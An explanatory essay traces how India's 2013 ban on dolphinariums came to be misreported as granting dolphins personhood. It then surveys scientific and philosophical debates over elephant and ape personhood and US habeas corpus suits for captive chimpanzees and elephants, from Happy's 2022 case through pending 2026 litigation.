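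In the seventh recital the Authority adds that cetaceans do not survive well in captivity, which can alter their behavior and cause extreme distress.

The circular then states that the ministry has "decided not to allow establishment of dolphinarium in the country" and advises state governments to reject any proposal involving the import or capture of cetaceans for commercial entertainment, exhibition or interaction. This operative part does not mention persons or rights, change the legal status of dolphins, or give anyone the power to sue on their behalf. It also does not mention captivity for research.

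The Authority could have reached the same decision on the same legal basis without the sixth recital. But officials presumably included the opinion in that recital because they found it persuasive, and few governments have cited it, so campaigners had some reason to be pleased.

### How the story changed

Much of the misreporting came from small changes to the sixth recital. Down To Earth's *Environment ministry says dolphins are ‘non-human persons’* split the sentence in two, so that the second half read as the ministry's own conclusion. Coelho also attributed the words to the government, and began by saying that India had "officially recognized" dolphins as persons "whose rights to life and liberty must be respected". The circular does not include those rights, which are in the Helsinki Declaration that Coelho quoted later in the same article. Ruhr University Bochum's *Is Dolphin Cognition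 Special?* (2014) has an ellipsis where the recital mentioned the scientists: "cetaceans...should be seen as 'non-human persons'".

The claims grew over the summer. Daily Kos' *Thoughts on Non Human Persons*, a blog post from the end of July, said India had apparently created a new category of legal entity. Global Voices' *India sees dolphins as non human persons* (2013) relayed praise for an "Indian law", and Scoop's *Dolphins Granted Non-Human Personhood* (2013) carried a press release saying the government had "granted" this status. Even the Kimmela Center's *India Bans Dolphinariums*, which reproduces the recital almost in full, describes it as an acknowledgement that dolphins are persons with basic rights. PETA, the animal rights group, more carefully wrote that the ministry had "referenced scientists' calls" for such recognition.

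io9 published a correction, *No, India did not just grant dolphins the status of humans* (Gizmodo). The writer called the ban "absolutely awesome" but explained that India had not given dolphins legal personhood. Dvorsky, who wrote for io9, may be the author. The exact date is uncertain, but the writer describes the news as a few months old and the Nonhuman Rights Project's first lawsuit as still to come, which suggests the second half of 2013.

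The correction is right on the main point but repeats part of the error. The writer claims the Indian government said that dolphins "should" be recognized as legal persons. The circular instead reports scientists' view of how people should see dolphins, and it does not use the term "legal person." The writer also credits the government with abolishing the use of dolphins in theme parks, although India had not had a dolphin show for more than a decade.

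No statement by the IEET itself about the circular is known. FIAPO thanked many organizations in its dossier, but not the IEET, and there is no sign that the institute took part in the Indian campaign.

### Did the Helsinki Declaration lead to the ban?

Werner (2013) wrote in *India agrees dolphins as persons* that the Indian decision was "based upon" the Helsinki Declaration. Filippo Bertoni and Uli Beisel, who study relations between humans and other species, made a similar claim in *Society & Space*. The circular does not name the Declaration, and the other evidence supports only a weaker connection.

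The idea could have reached the ministry indirectly. Marino had helped write the Declaration and advised FIAPO, and the charity that maintains the Declaration's website had made many of its publications available. Puja Mitra, FIAPO's campaign manager, told Coelho that the group's evidence "introduced the concept of non-human persons". The main text of the dossier, which FIAPO reissued in 2020, doesn't use that phrase or mention the Declaration. But the original dossier had a May 2012 press release attached, in which PETA's Indian branch said that experts at the AAAS meeting had argued for treating dolphins as nonhuman "persons". This was probably the Vancouver session at which Marino and White presented the Declaration.

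That might explain the wording of the sixth recital, but not the ban. The ministry had opposed the Sindhudurg park since 2011, citing wildlife law and the rules for zoos, and the minister gave similar grounds for the refusal on 8 May. Other countries had also restricted captivity without the Declaration. Chile banned the public display of most marine mammals in 2005, five years before the Helsinki meeting. The Declaration's supporters called the circular "a significant step forward" in Cetacean Rights' *India cites dolphin personhood in ban on dolphinaria* (2013), but did not claim to have caused it.

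Other groups claimed credit. The Kimmela Center wrote that the evidence it had helped to provide "convinced the Indian government". Nanditha Krishna of the C.P. Ramaswamy Institute told Animal People that her institute's environmental center had stopped the Kochi park, with help from the Blue Cross of India and others. The dates fit better with a different explanation, that officials already opposed the parks and took further arguments from campaigners. The campaign may still have mattered, because state governments were pressing ahead with the parks despite the ministry's objections.

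### Objections to ranking animals by intelligence

Francione, who also objected to the IEET's short list of species, received so many questions about Coelho's report that he replied in the Abolitionist Approach's *Sentience and Personhood*. He reprinted a 2005 essay against what he calls the "similar-minds" approach, which gives animals more protection the more their minds resemble ours. He pointed out that no human can fly or breathe under water unaided, and asked why recognizing oneself in a mirror is morally better than flying. He answered that we say it is, and that it is in our interest to say so.

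One could reply that an ability matters when it affects what can harm an animal. If dolphins form lasting bonds, for example, separating them does more harm. But flight matters in the same way, since caging harms a bird that can fly more than a flightless one. This reply therefore supports asking what each species needs, as White did, more than it supports ranking species by intelligence.

Bertoni and Beisel supported the ban but doubted its reasoning. They asked how anyone measures intelligence across species, and whether less intelligent animals deserve less protection. They thought that inviting cetaceans into the "exclusive club" of persons extends human exceptionalism to a few more species and leaves the hierarchy in place. They drew on Vinciane Despret, whose work suggests that researchers should study an animal's abilities as they emerge in a living context instead of trying to isolate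 pure intelligence. They thought laws should likewise protect dolphins together with the rivers and oceans they live in.

Bertoni and Beisel wrongly took the Authority to have "recognised" cetaceans as persons. They also suggested that it could have referred more explicitly to the effects of moving dolphins into aquariums, but the seventh recital already deals with the effects of captivity. Their point about habitat is stronger, because a ban on dolphin shows does not stop the habitat loss facing the endangered Ganges river dolphin. Belinda Wright of the Wildlife Protection Society of India told Coelho that there had been "very little action" on the national plan for that species.

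### The circular's force, and later claims to personhood

Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *India Ministry of Environment & Forests Policy*, list the circular as still in effect, although they too write that the ministry "declared" that dolphins should be seen as persons. The circular works as a national ban because no zoo can open without approval from the body that issued it. Within a week, Kochi's development authority withdrew the licenses for its dolphin park. "It is illegal now," the authority's chairman, N. Venugopal, told Coelho.

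The circular has limited legal force. The ministry only advises the states, and because the policy is not an act of parliament, a later government could presumably withdraw it without passing a new law. Even then, a developer would have to convince the Zoo Authority that a dolphinarium serves conservation.

Courts have addressed legal personhood more directly. In 2012 a US federal court heard PETA's argument, on behalf of Tilikum and other orcas at SeaWorld, that their captivity was slavery under the Thirteenth Amendment. The court held that the amendment applies only to persons and that an orca is not one. In 2018, however, India's High Court of Uttarakhand declared all animals, including aquatic ones, to be legal entities with rights. That ruling is binding only within the state, according to ThePrint's *Pacific islands leaders grant whales & dolphins ‘personhood’ status*, and India's Supreme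 Court has not granted personhood to any animal.

ThePrint's main subject was a 2024 declaration in which Indigenous leaders from New Zealand, Tonga, Tahiti and the Cook Islands, including the Māori king, Tūheitia, recognized whales, dolphins and porpoises as legal persons. They listed rights including life, freedom of movement, natural behavior and a healthy environment. They based these rights on the animals' importance to ecosystems as well as their intelligence, which is closer to what Bertoni and Beisel wanted.

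The Pacific leaders stated outright what the Indian ministry had only attributed to scientists, but they lacked the ministry's power to enforce it. They did not sign on behalf of governments, so their declaration is not a treaty, which is an agreement between states. ThePrint nevertheless calls it an international treaty and describes the four places themselves as granting the status. The declaration may influence legislators, as well as communities that accept the leaders' authority, but it does not by itself bind a court, a shipping company or a fishing fleet.

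## Elephants, apes and other candidate species

The IEET's 2011 list of candidate species included cetaceans, great apes, elephants and parrots, but the list was not fixed. In late 2013, Dvorsky advertised the program's Yale conference in the io9 article *Peter Singer and David Brin to speak at animal personhood conference*, where he called for legal personhood for dolphins, whales, elephants and all great apes but did not mention parrots. He also wrote that India had "at least in principle" named dolphins as persons, a milder version of an error that was common that year.

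The program gave general reasons for choosing these species. Dvorsky had earlier cited the animals' mental traits and vulnerability to distress, and in 2013 he called them "highly sapient". Elephants are a good test of this reasoning because scientists, philosophers and judges have all considered their case, and all three groups have discussed one elephant, Happy.

### What elephants can do

In 2006 Diana Reiss, who had tested dolphins with Marino, and her colleagues Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal reported a mirror test on three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo in New York. One of them, Happy, touched the mark on her head with her trunk, but the other two did not touch theirs. This shows that at least one elephant can recognize herself. The other two elephants' failures are only weak evidence that they cannot, since an animal that covers itself in mud and dust may not care about one more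 mark.

The evidence on memory comes from many more animals. Much of it appears in a petition that the Nonhuman Rights Project filed in November 2017 for three elephants at the Commerford Zoo in Connecticut. *What Elephants Can Do*, by Zabel and Wise, draws on statements from elephant researchers. Zabel and Wise wrote as advocates, but they described several experiments in enough detail for readers to assess them.

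In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, Karen McComb and colleagues played recorded calls to wild elephants. Adult females knew the calls of elephants from an average of 14 families, or about 100 individuals. They answered calls from their own family and walked toward the loudspeaker. They listened to families they often met but stayed relaxed, and they bunched together and retreated when they heard near-strangers. McComb also found that older matriarchs responded more strongly to the roars of male lions, the most dangerous predators, than younger matriarchs, who underreacted. This suggests that elephants keep learning for decades and that their families benefit from it.

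Other researchers at Amboseli let elephants smell clothes worn by different people. The elephants were more likely to run from the scent of Maasai men, who sometimes spear elephants, than that of Kamba men, who farm and pose little threat. In another experiment, researchers moved samples of fresh urine and found that elephants reacted when a relative's scent was somewhere unexpected. The elephants seemed to keep track of at least 17 family members. Zabel and Wise inferred that an elephant's working memory is much larger than a human's, which holds around seven items. But the human figure comes from a different kind of task, and people can also keep track of where many relatives are.

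Elephants respond to their dead in ways that few other animals do. In experiments, wild African elephants took more interest in elephant bones than in those of other species. Observers have often seen elephants try to lift a dying companion, stand guard over the body and cover it with earth and branches. The petition describes this as grief and as evidence that elephants understand death is permanent. That may be right, but observers have to infer it from posture and slow movements. The petition also describes a family that chased off a researcher's team and then "high-fived" with their trunks, but calling the gesture a high-five assumes that the elephants were celebrating.

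### Does this make an elephant a person?

In *Elephants, Personhood, and Moral Status*, the philosopher DeGrazia (2023) thought the evidence nearly sufficient to consider elephants persons. In his view, a being is a person if it has significant intelligence, a rich emotional life, an awareness of itself in relation to others, and "narrative self-awareness", a sense of its own life as a story, with detailed memories of the past and plans beyond the immediate future. This last condition is close to Locke's idea of a person and requires more than recognizing a mark in a mirror or remembering a voice.

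DeGrazia concluded that elephants meet the first three conditions. He thought it possible, and maybe probable, that mature elephants also have narrative self-awareness. Because he was not confident of this, he called them "borderline persons". He argued that borderline persons should have full moral status and basic rights, as toddlers do, and that the law should treat them as persons.

The comparison with toddlers is the weakest part of DeGrazia's argument. Someone could believe that toddlers have rights because they are human, or because they will grow into persons, and neither reason applies to elephants. DeGrazia suggested that "all reasonable views" would accept borderline personhood as enough, but a defender of human exceptionalism would not. Still, his approach has a practical advantage, since people can protect an elephant without first proving that she thinks of her life as a story.

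Whether elephants qualify as persons depends on the definition. Mary Anne Warren focused on moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons, and Daniel Dennett included language among his conditions. Elephants would probably fail both tests. They are more likely to meet Peter Singer's criteria of rationality and self-consciousness. Philosophers can still agree about a particular elephant without sharing a definition. Singer, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum all supported the attempt to move the elephant Happy to a sanctuary. The National Association for Biomedical Research filed an opposing brief arguing that there was no defensible basis for giving animals the right in question.

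DeGrazia also said that recognizing elephants as persons would make it murder to kill one for ivory. Nobody could force elephants to perform in circuses, carry tourists or live apart from their families, or ruin the habitat that a herd depends on. People could still keep an elephant in captivity if that were the best option for the animal, just as parents may restrict a child's freedom for the child's own good.

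### The Yale conference

The IEET brought many of these views together at a conference called Personhood Beyond the Human, held at Yale University from 6 to 8 December 2013. It organized the event with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and two other Yale groups. BioEdge had named the Nonhuman Rights Project as a sponsor, but Dvorsky, reporting for the IEET, called it an endorser whose members attended and spoke.

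The Nonhuman Rights Project had brought its first lawsuits, on behalf of captive chimpanzees in New York, days earlier. Its founder, the lawyer Steven Wise, explained the two arguments he had put to the judges. His liberty argument was that chimpanzees are autonomous and that autonomy qualifies a being for a right to liberty. His equality argument was that the law should treat beings with the same relevant capacities alike. Wise sought only protection from interference, and he rejected the idea that rights require responsibilities, since children have many rights without having responsibilities. The judges had all dismissed the suits, though one told him he had made a great argument.

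Marino, the group's science director, held up a thick stack of affidavits in which scientists credited chimpanzees with a sense of self, awareness of others, complex problem solving and "mental time travel", the ability to think about past and future events. She said her group had no bias toward chimpanzees and was starting with the "lowest hanging fruit". This makes sense for a lawyer who needs expert witnesses, but it favors the animals that scientists have studied most and could exclude a species only because nobody had tested it.

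Several speakers preferred a simpler test based on sentience, the capacity to feel. Lori Gruen, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, said that science cannot prove that great apes are persons because personhood is a normative concept, much as Macklin had argued thirty years earlier. Gruen thought an animal's capacity to suffer mattered more than any special ability. Robert C. Jones and Saskia Stucki also emphasized sentience. Singer, who gave the opening address, said that animals matter because their suffering matters. This is consistent with his stricter definition of a person, because he thinks a being's suffering counts whether or not it is a person.

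Karen Davis, an animal rights activist, objected to comparing animals with children or disabled people. She said a hen has the mind of a competent mother. Wynn Schwartz of Harvard set a much higher standard for personhood that included aesthetic and ethical capacities. The philosopher Samir Chopra argued that thinking about personhood for artificial agents could make people more sympathetic to animals' rights, according to the abstract in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Personhood Beyond the Human*.

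Dvorsky was pleased that so many speakers had looked beyond great apes, cetaceans and elephants. But besides suggesting additional species, the advocates of sentience had, like Francione, challenged the program's reason for singling out animals with sophisticated minds.

### Why the lists differ

In the IEET's journal the following year, Riddle examined six problems with deciding which animals are persons. She treated sentience as a threshold and then considered self-awareness, agency (in which she included intelligence) and social life, each of which produces a different list of species. By her account, chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and magpies pass the mirror test. Intelligence would add black bears, which can count, and crows and octopuses, which are good at solving problems. Requiring a social life would exclude octopuses.

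Some of the inconsistency comes from the experiments, since an animal may fail because the test was poorly designed. A mirror suits animals that rely on sight, but bears and dogs rely more on smell. An elephant may not pick up a stick as a tool because holding it blocks its trunk, which it also uses to smell. Elephants did better in the mirror test once researchers gave them a mirror eight feet square.

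Riddle blamed the rest on self-interest. People who call an animal a person take on duties toward it, so they are tempted to deny personhood to animals when granting it would disrupt their own habits. She wrote that crows are intelligent and self-aware enough to deserve moral standing, yet communities poison them as pests. Her explanation might also apply to parrots, which many people keep as pets, although Dvorsky did not give this reason for leaving them out.

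Her evidence was uneven. She relied partly on news reports, and repeated a story that dozens of elephants came to the conservationist Lawrence Anthony's home to mourn him after he died. Their arrival, if it happened as told, does not show that they knew he had died. She was more persuasive in doubting that recognizing personhood would be enough to change people's behavior. Most people already agree that every human is a person, and she cited an estimate that nearly 30 million people were living in slavery.

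### The first chimpanzee suits

Activists had gone to court before the Nonhuman Rights Project did. In 2007 an Austrian shelter faced bankruptcy, and supporters of Matthew Hiasl Pan, a chimpanzee who lived there, wanted to set up a fund for his care. Riddle recounts that the courts refused to appoint a guardian to receive the money because they regarded the chimpanzee as one of the shelter's assets. An appeal to the European Court of Human Rights also failed.

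The Nonhuman Rights Project instead used habeas corpus, which allows a detained person, or someone acting for that person, to challenge the detention in court. In December 2013 the group sought it for Tommy, a chimpanzee kept in a cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, New York, and Kiko, a chimpanzee kept in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. It argued that confining a chimpanzee at all was unlawful and asked the courts to send both animals to a sanctuary. It did not allege cruelty or ask for better cages.

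The trial judges refused because a chimpanzee is not a "person". In 2014 an appeals court in Albany added that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" and so should not have legal rights. Fahey (2026) recounts this history in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*. He was a judge on the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, when it declined to hear the chimpanzees' cases in 2015 and 2018. He wrote a separate opinion in 2018, and he now argues that a right to liberty should depend on a being's autonomy, not on its ability to bear duties.

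### Happy's case

The group then sued on behalf of Happy, who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. Since 2002 the zoo had euthanized two of her companions, and it kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because they were hostile to each other. In June 2022 the Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Happy.

In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote that it was essentially undisputed that elephants have self-awareness, long-term memory, empathy and intentional communication. But she held that these abilities do not determine who can use habeas corpus, which protects humans "because they are humans", a view Hughes had called human-racism. The majority therefore agreed with the IEET and its allies about what elephants can do, but rejected, at least for the purposes of this writ, the claim that those capacities make a being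 a person whatever its species.

DiFiore also wrote that animals can take on legal duties "neither individually nor collectively", while the human species can. Her argument does not exclude infants, who have no duties, because it applies to the species as a whole. Shook had appealed to kinds in a similar way to exclude animals from personhood. Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, favors a theory on which infants are "passive" legal persons, with rights but no duties, and there is no obvious reason why an animal could not have that status too.

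The majority also objected that New York generally reserves habeas corpus for people entitled to immediate release, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary, another form of confinement. This objection is serious under the state's rules but weaker philosophically because, as DeGrazia argued, a child can have rights and still need someone to restrict its freedom.

Finally, DiFiore predicted that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact", because it would call into question farming, medical research, service animals and pet ownership, and courts would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified. The Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022) reported that the zoo had given a similar warning. Her prediction may be exaggerated, since a ruling about elephants need not cover cows. But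 the Yale speakers and Riddle's survey support her point about standards, since even sympathetic experts disagree about which species should qualify.

The group's experts described elephants in general but did not comment on Happy's own circumstances or care, although she was the best-known elephant in the scientific literature on self-recognition. The zoo's chief veterinarian thought moving her would put her health at risk.

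The two dissenters, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, pointed out that people had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people and abused women and children before the law fully recognized their rights. DiFiore called the comparison with an elephant "odious". Wilson proposed that judges weigh the value of confining an animal to the animal itself, its captor and society against the value of releasing it. The majority replied that this test addresses where Happy would be better off, when courts should decide whether her detention is legal.

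Prall explains that both dissenters thought Happy could use the writ because she had a right to liberty, whether or not she was a legal person. They were willing to grant the practical result the campaign wanted without relying on personhood, its central idea. Prall likewise recommends that courts and legislatures first recognize some basic rights for sentient animals, with personhood perhaps following.

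### Rulings since Happy

No American court had granted habeas corpus to an animal when DiFiore wrote, although a judge in Argentina had done so for a chimpanzee named Cecilia in 2016. American courts have continued to refuse. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, by a vote of 6–0 according to the ABA Journal. The court held that the state's habeas law applies only to persons and not to animals, however cognitively or socially sophisticated they may be, according to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025).

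Later that year the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo, and in 2026 the state's supreme court declined to review the decision. Coleman (2026) reported in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* that Justice Elizabeth Welch would have taken the case because of the evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn".

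A Pennsylvania appeals court was blunter in denying habeas corpus to five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Judge Kunselman (2026) wrote, "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Chattels are movable property, so this reasoning is circular: the group was asking the court to stop treating elephants as property. The trial judge, Mary McGinley, whose opinion the appeals court adopted, noted that state law defines "person" to include corporations, trusts and natural persons, and that dictionaries define a natural person as a human being. She called the group's goal "laudable" but thought it was a matter for the legislature. The appeals court's decision is non-precedential.

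The most important open case concerns Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. Hawaii's intermediate appeals court ruled against them in January 2026. Presiding Judge Hiraoka (2026) held in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu* that the ordinary meaning of "person" excludes animals. He cited a 1980 theft case in which the court decided that a dolphin was not "any other person" whom a defendant could claim to be protecting. His two colleagues wrote separately that they might sympathize with the elephants, but that the Nonhuman Rights Project should ask the legislature to change the law. The group had called that suggestion an abdication of judicial duty.

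The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal in its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), dated 10 June. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Hawaii Supreme Court Hearing* gave the date of the argument as 9 November, and Ladao (2026), in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*, reported on it soon afterward. No ruling was known by early December. Agreeing to hear the case does not show which way the judges lean, since New York's highest court also agreed to hear Happy's. Even a victory might not free the elephants immediately. Fahey, who supports them, asked that they receive at least a hearing on the merits.
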